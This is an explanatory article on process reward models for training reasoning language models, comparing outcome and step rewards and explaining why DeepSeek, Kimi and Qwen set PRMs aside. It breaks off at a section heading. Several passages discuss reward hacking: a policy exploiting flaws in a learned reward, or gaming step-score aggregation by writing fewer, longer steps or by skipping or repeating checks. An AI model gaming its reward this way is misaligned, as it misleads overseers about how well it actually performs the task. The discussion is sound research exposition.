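# Why developers of reasoning models set process reward models aside: the practical obstacles they reported

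## What a process reward model is and where it enters training

A process reward model (PRM) is a trained model that scores each step of a language model's reasoning. Most work on PRMs concerns mathematics, where solutions have visible steps and an early error can invalidate all the later ones. By the end of 2024, several groups had released open PRMs, and some had used them to train language models. In January 2025, two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and the Kimi team at Moonshot AI, reported strong reasoning models trained without a PRM, and the Qwen team at Alibaba described problems it had encountered while building its own. Understanding the practical obstacles they described requires some knowledge of how developers train a reasoning model and where they could use step scores.

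### Learning from a checked answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Any reasoning it writes out before answering is called its *chain of thought*. Recent reasoning models write chains of thought thousands of tokens long, in which they try an approach, check it, backtrack and correct themselves.

Developers improve these chains with reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the *policy*, chooses each next piece of text based on the question and the text so far. It writes many solutions, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward solutions more likely.

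When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a very simple procedure can check the model's answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had the model put its final answer in a box so that a fixed program could compare it with the right one. For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the model's code against test cases. Such a program is called a *rule-based verifier*, and it produces an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual name for this arrangement, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

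### One solution, scored both ways

A baker buys 5 boxes of 12 eggs, uses 14 eggs, and gives half of what is left to a neighbour. How many eggs does the neighbour get? The answer is 23. Suppose the policy writes three steps and gets the subtraction wrong (the PRM scores here are invented):

| Step | What the policy wrote | Outcome reward | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 12 = 60 eggs bought | – | 0.9 |
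| 2 | 60 − 14 = 44 eggs left | – | 0.1 |
| 3 | 44 ÷ 2 = 22, so the neighbour gets 22 | 0 | 0.1 |

The outcome reward is a single 0 at the end, and it would also be 0 if the policy had written nonsense from the first line. The PRM scores show where the mistake is. Step 3 scores low even though 22 is half of 44, because the scores follow the convention in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). That paper's labels record whether the steps *so far* are correct, so everything from the first major mistake onwards counts as incorrect.

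Written as a function, a PRM takes the question $q$ and the steps up to step $j$, and returns a score for step $j$:

$$\text{PRM}(q, s_1, \dots, s_j) \in [0,1]$$

*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares the process reward model with the outcome reward model (ORM), which takes all the steps and returns a single assessment, $\text{ORM}(q, s_1, \dots, s_n)$. An ORM is also a trained model, and it estimates whether the final answer is right, which helps when no answer key is available. A rule-based verifier checks the final answer against an answer key.

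To build a PRM, developers usually fine-tune a language model on solutions in which each step $j$ has a label $y_j$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_j [y_j \log r_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-r_j)]$, where $r_j$ is the PRM's score for step $j$. The labels can come from people or from Monte Carlo estimation, which samples completions from each step and counts how many reach the right answer.

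A PRM score rates whether the current step is correct. It is easy to confuse with a *value*, which is the probability that the policy reaches the right answer from a given point. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the Qwen team's account, distinguishes PRMs from value models on this basis. A policy that habitually rechecks its arithmetic might still get to 23 after writing "44 eggs left", so the value at that point could be 0.6 even though the step is wrong.

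### From step scores to one score

Ranking whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiply the step scores and interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct. The egg solution gets 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, while a correct solution with three scores of 0.9 gets 0.729. Wang, Li and colleagues instead use the lowest step score, which gives the egg solution 0.1 and the correct solution 0.9.

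Keeping only the last step's score also gives 0.1 against 0.9 here, but whether that rule works depends on how the PRM learned to score steps. If it scored each step in isolation, it might give the halving in step 3 a 0.9, and the flawed solution would pass.

Multiplying the step scores penalises long solutions. A correct twenty-step solution scoring 0.9 on each step gets 0.12, while a three-step solution scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.16. Lightman and colleagues noted this bias but found that it made little difference to their results. Picking from 1,860 solutions per problem, they solved 78.2% of their test problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum step score. When they counted steps labelled "neutral" as wrong, the product solved 77.4% and the minimum 77.8%. But their training data averages about eleven labelled steps per solution. A 300-step solution scoring 0.99 on every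 step would get only 0.05.

*PRISM* (2026) describes a newer scheme that gives the final answer priority over the steps. The verifier marks each step +1, 0 or −1 and separately checks the answer. Solutions that fail the answer check score below 0.3 and those that pass score at least 0.5, so the step marks only affect the ranking within each group.

### The advantage, and where step scores would enter

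DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO computes the *advantage*, which is how much better or worse a choice did than the policy's average from the same point. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, estimates the average with a second network that predicts value. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ solutions to one question and uses the group's own mean:

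$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

DeepSeek used groups of 16. With a group of four on the egg problem, one right and three wrong, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.433, so the right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a solution receives that solution's number. The correct multiplication in step 1 of the flawed solution is therefore pushed down exactly as hard as the bad subtraction. Over many samples this partly evens out, because correct first steps turn up more often in right solutions than in wrong ones. If all four solutions are wrong, every numerator is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026),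 so the division itself does no harm.)

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with step scores. A PRM scores every step of every solution in the group. The algorithm normalises those scores by the mean and standard deviation of all of them together, and a token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one:

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{j \,:\, \text{step } j \text{ ends at or after token } t} \tilde{r}_{i,j}$$

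Here are four solutions to the egg problem, scored under both schemes. The twelve step scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so normalizing turns each 0.9 into +1 and each 0.1 into −1.

| Solution | Step scores | Advantage from outcome reward, all steps | Advantage from step scores, steps 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | +1.73 | +3 / +2 / +1 |
| Halving wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | −0.58 | +1 / 0 / −1 |
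| Subtraction wrong | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.58 | −1 / −2 / −1 |
| Multiplication wrong | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.58 | −3 / −2 / −1 |

The solution that fails only at the halving now gets credit for its multiplication. But in the third row, a correct multiplication still ends up at −1 because the bad steps after it count against it. The numbers also depend on how the text is divided into steps. Splitting the fully correct solution into six steps of 0.9 instead of three raises the advantage of its first token from 3 to about 4.9.

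A more cautious design adds a weighted step term to the outcome advantage. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) does this for models that answer questions by searching over several rounds.

### Picking solutions and training on the scores

A PRM can be used without changing the policy. In *best-of-N*, the policy generates N complete solutions, and the PRM acts as a verifier by scoring them so that the highest-scoring one can be kept. The baseline is *majority voting*, which takes the most common final answer and needs no verifier. The ceiling is the share of problems on which at least one of the N solutions is right. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven benchmarks and got 66.2% for majority voting and 74.7% for the ceiling, so a perfect verifier would have beaten majority voting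 by 8.5 percentage points.

A PRM can also guide a search by scoring partial solutions, so that the system drops bad ones early. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues scored 1 to 2 points worse when they chose among candidates after every step than when they ranked finished solutions.

A PRM can also supply the reward during training. Wang, Li and colleagues tested a PRM in both roles on MATH, a set of competition problems. When the PRM chose among 256 solutions to each problem from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for majority voting. When the PRM supplied the reward in PPO training, the much smaller Mistral-7B improved from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an ORM supplied it.

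The developers' complaints are mostly about training. When a PRM overrates a bad solution in best-of-N, the result is one wrong answer, but during training, each update makes the model produce more of whatever the PRM overrates. This is *reward hacking*, raising the reward by exploiting flaws in how it is measured without doing the task better. DeepSeek cited it as a reason not to use trained reward models of either kind for its reasoning tasks.

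### ProcessBench

Best-of-N grades a PRM by final answers, which are at best indirect evidence that it can find a mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability directly, using 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each. The team kept a solution only if three experts agreed, consulting at most five. It discarded roughly 30% of solutions under this rule, which it acknowledges may have removed some of the hardest cases.

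In the test, a verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. A PRM's answer is the first step it scores below a threshold, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets at 0.5.

The headline figure is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions ($a$) and accuracy on correct ones ($b$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Because F1 is a harmonic mean, a verifier can't score well by approving every solution. One PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data located the error in 4.0% of the flawed solutions to the hardest problems and passed 95.0% of the correct ones. The plain average of those two figures is 49.5, but the F1 is only 7.7.

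### Why step feedback looked promising

The basic argument for process reward models is that they help with credit assignment. Lightman and colleagues point out that most sampled solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so labeling a whole solution "wrong" gives little information. Step labels show where the solution went wrong.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison, on grade-school word problems with a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often human raters found at least one wrong step. Each system chose its answer from 96 samples.

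| Training | How it chose | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
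| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained only on whether their final answers were correct solved almost as many problems as models trained to imitate worked solutions, and they needed a few tokens of supervision per question instead of hundreds. But about one in five of their correct answers came from reasoning that contained a wrong step. In one example, the model reached the correct total of 12 face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

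Trained reward models cut reasoning errors sharply, but the case for labelling every step was weaker. The ORM had the lowest error rate in the table, at 3.4%, but its lead over the PRM was well within the noise, since that figure could be anything from 0.0% to 6.8% depending on whether one rater or both had to object. Although the ORM was trained only on final answers, it agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They also warned that this result might be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom produces the right number.

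On harder mathematics, solutions that reach the right answer quite often contain a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues found one in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to problems in Omni-MATH, their hardest set. An outcome reward would have given all of these solutions full credit.

DeepSeek itself had evidence in favour of step scores. In *DeepSeekMath*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO did better on two benchmarks when it received step scores than when it received one score per solution. But both versions took their scores from a trained reward model, so the experiment did not compare a PRM with a simple check of the final answer under GRPO. The following year, DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of its R1 models.

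## What DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and others reported

Two short passages of *DeepSeek-R1*, one in the main text and one in the supplement, explain why DeepSeek left PRMs out. They make different claims, and neither gives figures.

### What DeepSeek wrote

In the main-text passage on DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards, DeepSeek says it used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they score outcomes or steps, because it had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. It adds that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training pipeline. Both objections apply equally to outcome reward models, and would hold even if everyone agreed on what a step is and how to label one.

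PRMs get a paragraph of their own in the supplement, under the heading of unsuccessful attempts from the early stages of the project. DeepSeek calls the PRM a reasonable method and then names three limitations that "may hinder its ultimate success":

- Defining a fine-grained step is hard in general reasoning.
- Telling whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labelling by hand doesn't scale.
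- A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the pipeline.

DeepSeek grants that PRMs are good at reranking a model's best N answers and at helping to guide a search. But in its own experiments, it found their advantages limited compared with the computation they added to large-scale reinforcement learning. This finding doesn't establish whether the PRM improved the policy slightly or not at all. DeepSeek also warns that its failures with PRMs and Monte Carlo tree search do not imply that these approaches can't produce effective reasoning models. Its attempt at tree search ran into trouble partly because the model that scored partial solutions was hard to train.

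The strength of the reward-hacking claim varies between passages. The main text describes neural reward models as "susceptible" to reward hacking, while the supplement says a PRM "inevitably" leads to it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) also discuss it among the limitations of their method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the work, where they write that a reward assigned by a model becomes "more susceptible to exploitation as training progresses". This wording is the most careful, and it ties the risk to the length of training, so a reward model might be safe for a few hundred updates but unsafe for ten thousand.

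DeepSeek's own practice fits that reading. It used neural reward models for general tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer. But it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage of training, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### The evidence behind it

Testing whether the benefit of step scores justifies the extra computation would require training the same policy with and without them, on the same problems and with the same computing budget. Neither passage reports such a comparison. The PRM paragraph refers to "our experiments" but doesn't identify the policy, the PRM or the source of the labels, and it gives no scores, so a reader can't tell how limited the advantages were. DeepSeek supports its claim that reward hacking is inevitable by citing a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues rather than reporting a PRM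 run of its own.

The timing of the attempts matters too. In the initial phase of the project DeepSeek was training models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and it reports that reinforcement learning on these consistently failed to produce meaningful gains on its main test, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. As the answers grew longer, the small models tended to repeat themselves and reasoned no more accurately. Substantial gains came only when DeepSeek moved to models of 32 billion parameters and more. If the PRM trials also used the small models, their failure says little about PRMs, because training was failing there anyway. The PRM paragraph doesn't settle this. (Small size can't be the whole explanation for the early trouble, either. In a separate DeepSeek experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model reached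 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, while the instruction-tuned version of that model scored 7.9%.)

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without a PRM, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting over 16 samples. A PRM therefore isn't necessary for results at this level, though this run doesn't show whether training with one would have been faster or reached higher accuracy.

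The size of the run makes the complaint about overhead easy to believe, since a PRM used during training would have had to process every solution. The run had 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 solutions per question, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. Each solution could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later.

DeepSeek's earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), however, reported that step scores helped a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Its first author, Zhihong Shao, also co-wrote the *Nature* article on DeepSeek-R1. The base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, roughly 500 times as many, though it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only some of them for each token.

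The two results are compatible. The 2024 experiment used a trained reward model on both sides of its comparison, so both risked reward hacking. It therefore couldn't show whether a PRM adds anything to a reward based on checking the answer.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 is probably the first major language model to be peer reviewed, and that DeepSeek responded to the referees by toning down its anthropomorphic descriptions and clarifying technical details such as the kinds of training data. In the published article, Guo and colleagues still explain the decision against neural reward models in almost the same words as before, and again give no measurement to support it.

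### Neural graders that both teams did use

"No neural reward models for reasoning" is a little broader than what DeepSeek recommends elsewhere. In its list of key findings, DeepSeek names two kinds of grader that have held up well against reward hacking: rule-based verifiers, and language models that compare the policy's answer with a known correct answer. It found the second kind particularly effective when the answer is a phrase or a single sentence. Similarly, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), from Moonshot AI, describes training a reward model to predict whether a free-form answer matches the reference answer.

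These graders are neural networks too, so a policy could in principle learn to exploit their errors. But their task is much easier than a PRM's. A grader checking "twenty-three eggs" against "23" only has to determine whether the two expressions mean the same thing. When a PRM judges step 140 of a long proof attempt, it has no correct step to compare against, so it has to do the mathematics. The objection is therefore really to grading without a reference. Two of DeepSeek's three limitations are also connected, since a PRM is open to exploitation largely because steps are difficult to judge and it sometimes judges them wrongly.

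DeepSeek had another reason for not scoring the reasoning. It skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions before training DeepSeek-R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model explores. It also designed the reward to place no constraints on the reasoning. DeepSeek doesn't list this concern among the limitations of PRMs, but it would also apply to a PRM that had learned from human ideas of a good step. The helpfulness reward for the final DeepSeek-R1 also covers only the summary the user sees, to minimize interference with the reasoning. The exception is safety, where a reward model reads the entire response, including the reasoning, and gives it a single score.

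### Kimi's alternative: search inside the chain of thought

The Kimi team presents leaving out PRMs as a simplification. It says that long contexts and a better training algorithm were enough for strong results "without relying on more complex techniques" such as tree search, value functions and PRMs. It reports 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and describes this as matching OpenAI's o1. Unlike DeepSeek, it doesn't attribute the decision to a failed PRM.

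It does give a reason why a separate scorer might be redundant. A conventional search over solutions keeps a tree of partial solutions. A second model, the critic, evaluates each partial solution $s$ and returns feedback $v(s)$ on how promising it is and whether it contains an error. The search then extends the most promising branch and repeats. The critic's role is close to that of a PRM guiding a search.

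The Kimi team's observation is that this whole procedure leaves a record, and the record is a sequence:

$$s_1, v(s_1), s_2, v(s_2), \dots$$

The partial solutions are text and the feedback can be too, so a single language model could write out the whole search as one long chain of thought, proposing a step, assessing it, and going back when the assessment is bad. In the egg problem from the previous section, an external critic would give "60 − 14 = 44" a low score and the search would drop that branch. A model that checks its own steps would instead write "60 − 14 = 44; check, 44 + 14 = 58, so that's wrong; 46" and carry on. Nobody has to label the check as good or bad, because the outcome reward will reinforce checks like this if they lead to right answers more often.

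On this view, lengthening the chain of thought is like increasing the search budget in a tree search, which is why the team put so much work into long contexts. It extended the context for reinforcement learning to 128,000 tokens and found that performance kept improving as the context grew. This is good evidence for long chains but weaker evidence against PRMs, since a policy that checks its own work could still make mistakes that an outside verifier would catch.

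The team also left out the value network that PPO uses, partly for efficiency and partly because it hypothesised that penalising a wrong step could discourage the policy from learning to recover from mistakes. It supports this hypothesis with a thought experiment about two possible next steps.

The Kimi team had no step verifier, so it filtered its training problems to reduce the number of right answers that came from wrong reasoning. It removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof-based questions. For the rest, it asked a model to guess the answer without any reasoning and discarded the problem if any of eight guesses was right. Allowing eight guesses makes the filter fairly strict, since someone guessing at random among four options would hit the right one within eight tries 90% of the time ($1 - 0.75^8$).

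This filter removes problems where a lucky guess earns full credit, but it can't catch flawed derivations that reach the right answer, which Zheng and colleagues found to be common on hard problems. It also excludes proofs, which have no short final answer to compare and are among the tasks where a working step verifier would be most useful.

Some models receive supervision on their reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. Moonshot AI first fine-tuned Kimi k1.5 on a small set of long chains of thought with verified reasoning, chosen to show planning, evaluation, reflection and exploration. DeepSeek likewise started the final DeepSeek-R1 from thousands of examples of readable reasoning. Both models had good reasoning to imitate, but the reward used afterwards did not score individual steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no such examples, so it shows more clearly what rewarding checked answers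 can do on its own.

### Qwen kept building PRMs

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team call PRMs a promising approach, describe what went wrong with their first attempts, and release two improved PRMs of 7 and 72 billion parameters. Their account is nonetheless sometimes cited alongside DeepSeek's as if both teams had given up on the method.

"The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning", from the Qwen team, reports that human step labels are prohibitively expensive, which pushes researchers towards automatic labelling. The best of the team's first PRMs, trained on labels from sampled completions, picked the right answer from eight solutions 65.5% of the time on average, slightly less often than majority voting. The team attributed much of the trouble to noisy labels. They trained a better PRM on about 40% of the data by keeping only the examples where the sampled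 labels and a model judge agreed on the location of the error.

Their other lesson is that best-of-N can mislead as a test, because it credits a PRM for choosing a solution with the right final answer even if the PRM missed flawed steps. When the team compared PRMs trained on four different sets of labels, the one with the highest best-of-8 accuracy came only third at finding errors on ProcessBench. The team also found that existing PRMs very often gave their lowest score within a solution to the step that states the final answer, which means they had shifted towards judging outcomes, as an ORM does.

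DeepSeek conceded that PRMs are good at reranking, but in the Qwen team's first trials they compared poorly with majority voting. Even good reranking wouldn't have shown that the PRMs could judge steps.

Of the three teams, Qwen gives by far the most evidence: the size of each dataset, the labelling procedure, and scores on seven benchmarks plus ProcessBench. But it tested its PRMs on choosing between finished solutions and on finding errors, so its results can't confirm or refute DeepSeek's complaint about using a PRM to supply the reward in a long training run.

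### How the claim hardened

Later researchers have stated DeepSeek's conclusion more strongly than DeepSeek did. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, a study from Huawei and two universities, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that DeepSeek's report demonstrated that PRMs "did not yield significant gains" in complex reasoning. DeepSeek said only that the advantages were limited relative to the overhead, and it published no numbers to support this.

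Feng and colleagues also list Kimi k1.5, Qwen's QwQ-32B and the open model Open-Reasoner-Zero as strong models that needed no step-level supervision. These models are further evidence that training can work without a PRM, but they don't show that a PRM wouldn't have helped.

In their own experiments, they asked reasoning models to find the first error in the ProcessBench solutions and compared them with PRMs. DeepSeek-R1 got an average F1 of 83.5 and QwQ-32B got 83.7, while Qwen's improved PRMs got 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion). The reasoning models did better even though the PRMs were trained specifically to spot errors. This fits the Kimi team's idea that the policy can take over the critic's role. However, the comparison isn't like for like, because a reasoning model can think at length before it answers, whereas this kind of PRM reads the solution once and outputs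 scores.

To see whether the ability comes from the training, they ran reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and tested it at intervals. Its ProcessBench scores rose together with its accuracy, and on the two easier sets of problems much of the rise came within the first 80 updates. Part of that early rise could be the base model learning to answer in the requested format.

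They also found that models judge solutions better when they can solve the problem themselves. By their counts, DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly on problems it could solve and 69% on problems it couldn't. Some of that gap must reflect difficulty, because hard problems are harder both to solve and to judge. The result is still awkward for any verifier, because training most needs reliable scores on problems the policy can't yet solve.

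Feng and colleagues then tested reranking, the use DeepSeek had recommended. They had Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM choose among 8 to 64 solutions to competition problems written by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The PRM helped little or not at all, and it often did worse than majority voting. Having the reasoning models rank their own solutions worked better, but on difficult problems fewer than 10% of the solutions they approved were correct. DeepSeek may therefore have overrated reranking for strong reasoning models, at least with the PRMs available in 2025.

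None of these reports compares a large reasoning run trained on checked answers with the same run plus a PRM, the experiment that would show whether PRMs help in training. The table lists what each report does contain.

| Developer or group | Date | Obstacle named | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, *DeepSeekMath* | 2024 | None; step scores helped | Comparison on two benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model; a trained reward model on both sides |
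| DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025, later revised | Defining a step; judging it; reward hacking and costly retraining; too little benefit for the added computation | Refers to its own experiments without figures; a strong model trained without a PRM |
| DeepSeek, Guo and colleagues | September 2025 | Reward hacking and retraining cost, for all neural reward models on reasoning tasks | An observation stated without figures |
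| Moonshot AI, *Kimi k1.5* | January 2025 | Added complexity; for value functions, a risk of discouraging useful exploration | A strong model trained without a PRM; a thought experiment |
| Alibaba, Zhang and colleagues | January 2025 | Expensive human labels; noisy sampled labels; best-of-N as a misleading test | Detailed comparisons on best-of-8 and ProcessBench; two released PRMs |
| Huawei and universities, Feng and colleagues | 2025 | Little or no gain from reranking the solutions of strong reasoning models | Reranking tests on competition problems; ProcessBench scores |

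## What counts as a step

DeepSeek's first objection to PRMs in *DeepSeek-R1* was that a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning. A PRM scores a text at particular places, so somebody must choose those places before anyone can label a step or train on it. Zhang and colleagues computed the training loss for their PRMs only at the last token of each step. Somebody must choose the places again when the finished PRM scores new text, which the policy may lay out differently from the training data.

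### Rules for cutting

The Qwen team split its solutions into steps at blank lines. *ConfSpec* (2026), a method for making reasoning models faster, does the same, on the grounds that the rule matches how these models format long chains of thought. A program can easily apply the rule to any text. But blank lines are a matter of layout, so the text between two of them may not be a "semantically coherent logical transformation", which is how *ConfSpec* describes a step. For example, models often put a blank line before and after a displayed equation, which makes the equation a step of its own and leaves the sentence that justifies it in the previous step.

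Some solutions have numbered steps, which show where the writer thought each one ended. This only works if the policy numbers its steps, and even then one model's "Step 2" may contain as much reasoning as another's steps 2 to 6. DeepSeek tried something similar in its tree search experiments, where it prompted the model to write tags marking the reasoning steps that the search needed, which left the definition of a step to the model under training.

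Cutting at sentences gives smaller pieces, but many sentences in a solution make no claim that could be wrong. "Let n be even" is an example. Single tokens remove the boundary question altogether, but a token says even less on its own, and labelling becomes very expensive. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight completions per step. At that rate, a 500-token solution needs 32 completions if it has four paragraphs and 4,000 if every token is a step. (Methods that derive token-level rewards from final answers avoid this bill.)

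For agents, which run commands or searches and read the results, the usual unit is the turn, which is everything the model writes before it receives the next tool result. A turn can be one trivial command or several pages of reasoning followed by a command.

### Four pieces or nine

Here is a correct solution to the egg problem, in four paragraphs:

1. The baker buys 5 boxes. Each holds 12 eggs, so that makes 60.
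2. She uses 14. 60 − 14 = 46, so 46 are left.
3. She gives away half. Half of 46 is 23. Check: 23 + 23 = 46.
4. So the neighbour gets 23 eggs. The answer is 23.

The same text has nine sentences. The example assumes that a PRM scores every step 0.95, however the text is divided into steps. The last two columns show what happens if one step in the middle scores 0.1 instead.

| How the scores combine | 4 steps | 9 steps | 4 steps, one at 0.1 | 9 steps, one at 0.1 |
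|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The product of the step scores drops from 0.81 to 0.63 even though the text of the solution stays the same. In training, a policy can exploit this by learning to write one very long step.

Taking the minimum score also favours cutting a solution into fewer, longer steps. The example above doesn't show this because its invented scores are all equal. Suppose instead that the PRM gives a low score to 5% of correct steps at random. A correct solution then avoids a false alarm with probability $0.95^4$, or 81%, when it has four steps, and $0.95^9$, or 63%, when it has nine. These are the same numbers as before.

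The last step's score doesn't depend on the number of steps, but it depends heavily on what that step contains. When the solution is split into sentences, the last step is "The answer is 23", which contains no reasoning. Whether its score reflects the earlier steps depends on how the training data was labeled. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on labels from sampled completions, while the product and the minimum worked better with labels from people or a model judge. They argue that sampled labels estimate the chance of eventual success, so the final estimate already takes the whole solution into account, and multiplying all the estimates counts the same uncertainty several times.

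Averaging step scores has the opposite fault from multiplying them, because splitting a solution into more steps hides errors. In a chain of 200 steps, one fatal step scored 0.1 among 199 scored 0.95 lowers the average only from 0.95 to 0.946.

### Cases where no cut looks right

*DeepSeek-R1* includes an excerpt in which an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero tries to solve $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and gets $x^4-2ax^2-x+(a^2-a)=0$. Then it writes "Wait, wait", returns to the original equation and squares it again to get $\sqrt{a+x}=a-x^2$. All the algebra shown is correct. The abandoned work makes more sense as a single attempt than as several separate steps. But nobody can tell where an attempt ends until the model drops it, and a verifier that guides a search has to score the work before then.

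The restart also repeats a squaring that the model had already done, and checks raise the same difficulty. In the egg solution, "Check: 23 + 23 = 46" adds nothing to the derivation, but deleting it raises the nine-step product from 0.63 to 0.66. Multiplying step scores therefore penalises a model for checking its work. DeepSeek's step-score version of GRPO adds up normalised step scores, so it can instead reward a model for repeating the check if the PRM gives that step an above-average score.

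A reader can't judge whether a line of code such as `else:` or `i += 1` is right without seeing the code around it. A whole function is easier to judge because it can be tested, but a step that large may be the entire answer.

An essay is easy to divide into paragraphs, but a paragraph that concedes an objection may be a strength or a weakness, depending on whether a later one answers it. DeepSeek notes that correctness becomes more subjective in long-form writing, even for a model that grades only the finished text. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2025) partly address this in *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling*. They have a language model compare good and bad outputs, store its reasons in a tree of criteria, and pick the relevant criteria for each step. On two benchmarks of general requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way came close to one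 trained on human step labels. The method helps with judging a paragraph, but it starts from output already divided into steps, so it doesn't settle whether a paragraph is the right unit to judge.

### Competition mathematics and formal proofs

DeepSeek's claim was about "general reasoning", and the difficulty is much smaller for tidy mathematical solutions. The Qwen team's improved PRMs, which did well at finding errors on ProcessBench, were trained on solutions split into steps at blank lines. A badly placed step boundary does limited harm in a solution that goes straight from question to answer, because a PRM that processes all the text so far will still have processed the error by the end of the step.

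Steps are harder to separate in long chains of thought on the same kind of problem. On a set of 2024 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of thinking per problem, while GPT-4o, which writes its solution directly, averaged 711 tokens of output. DeepSeek attributes the extra length to checking, correcting and backtracking, which make it hard to tell where one step ends and the next begins. The objection therefore applies to the search for a solution, but largely not to the mathematics in the final write-up.

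The problem of defining a step mostly disappears in formal proofs. A proof in a system such as Lean is typically a script of commands, each of which turns the current goal into simpler ones, so the language defines where a step ends. The proof checker rejects any invalid command. Steps still vary in size, since one automated command can do the work of twenty manual ones. A valid command can also lead to a goal that is impossible to prove, so scoring progress would still require something beyond the checker. And a model that thinks informally before writing the script still produces text without clear step boundaries, like any other reasoning model.

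### Cutting where the model hesitates

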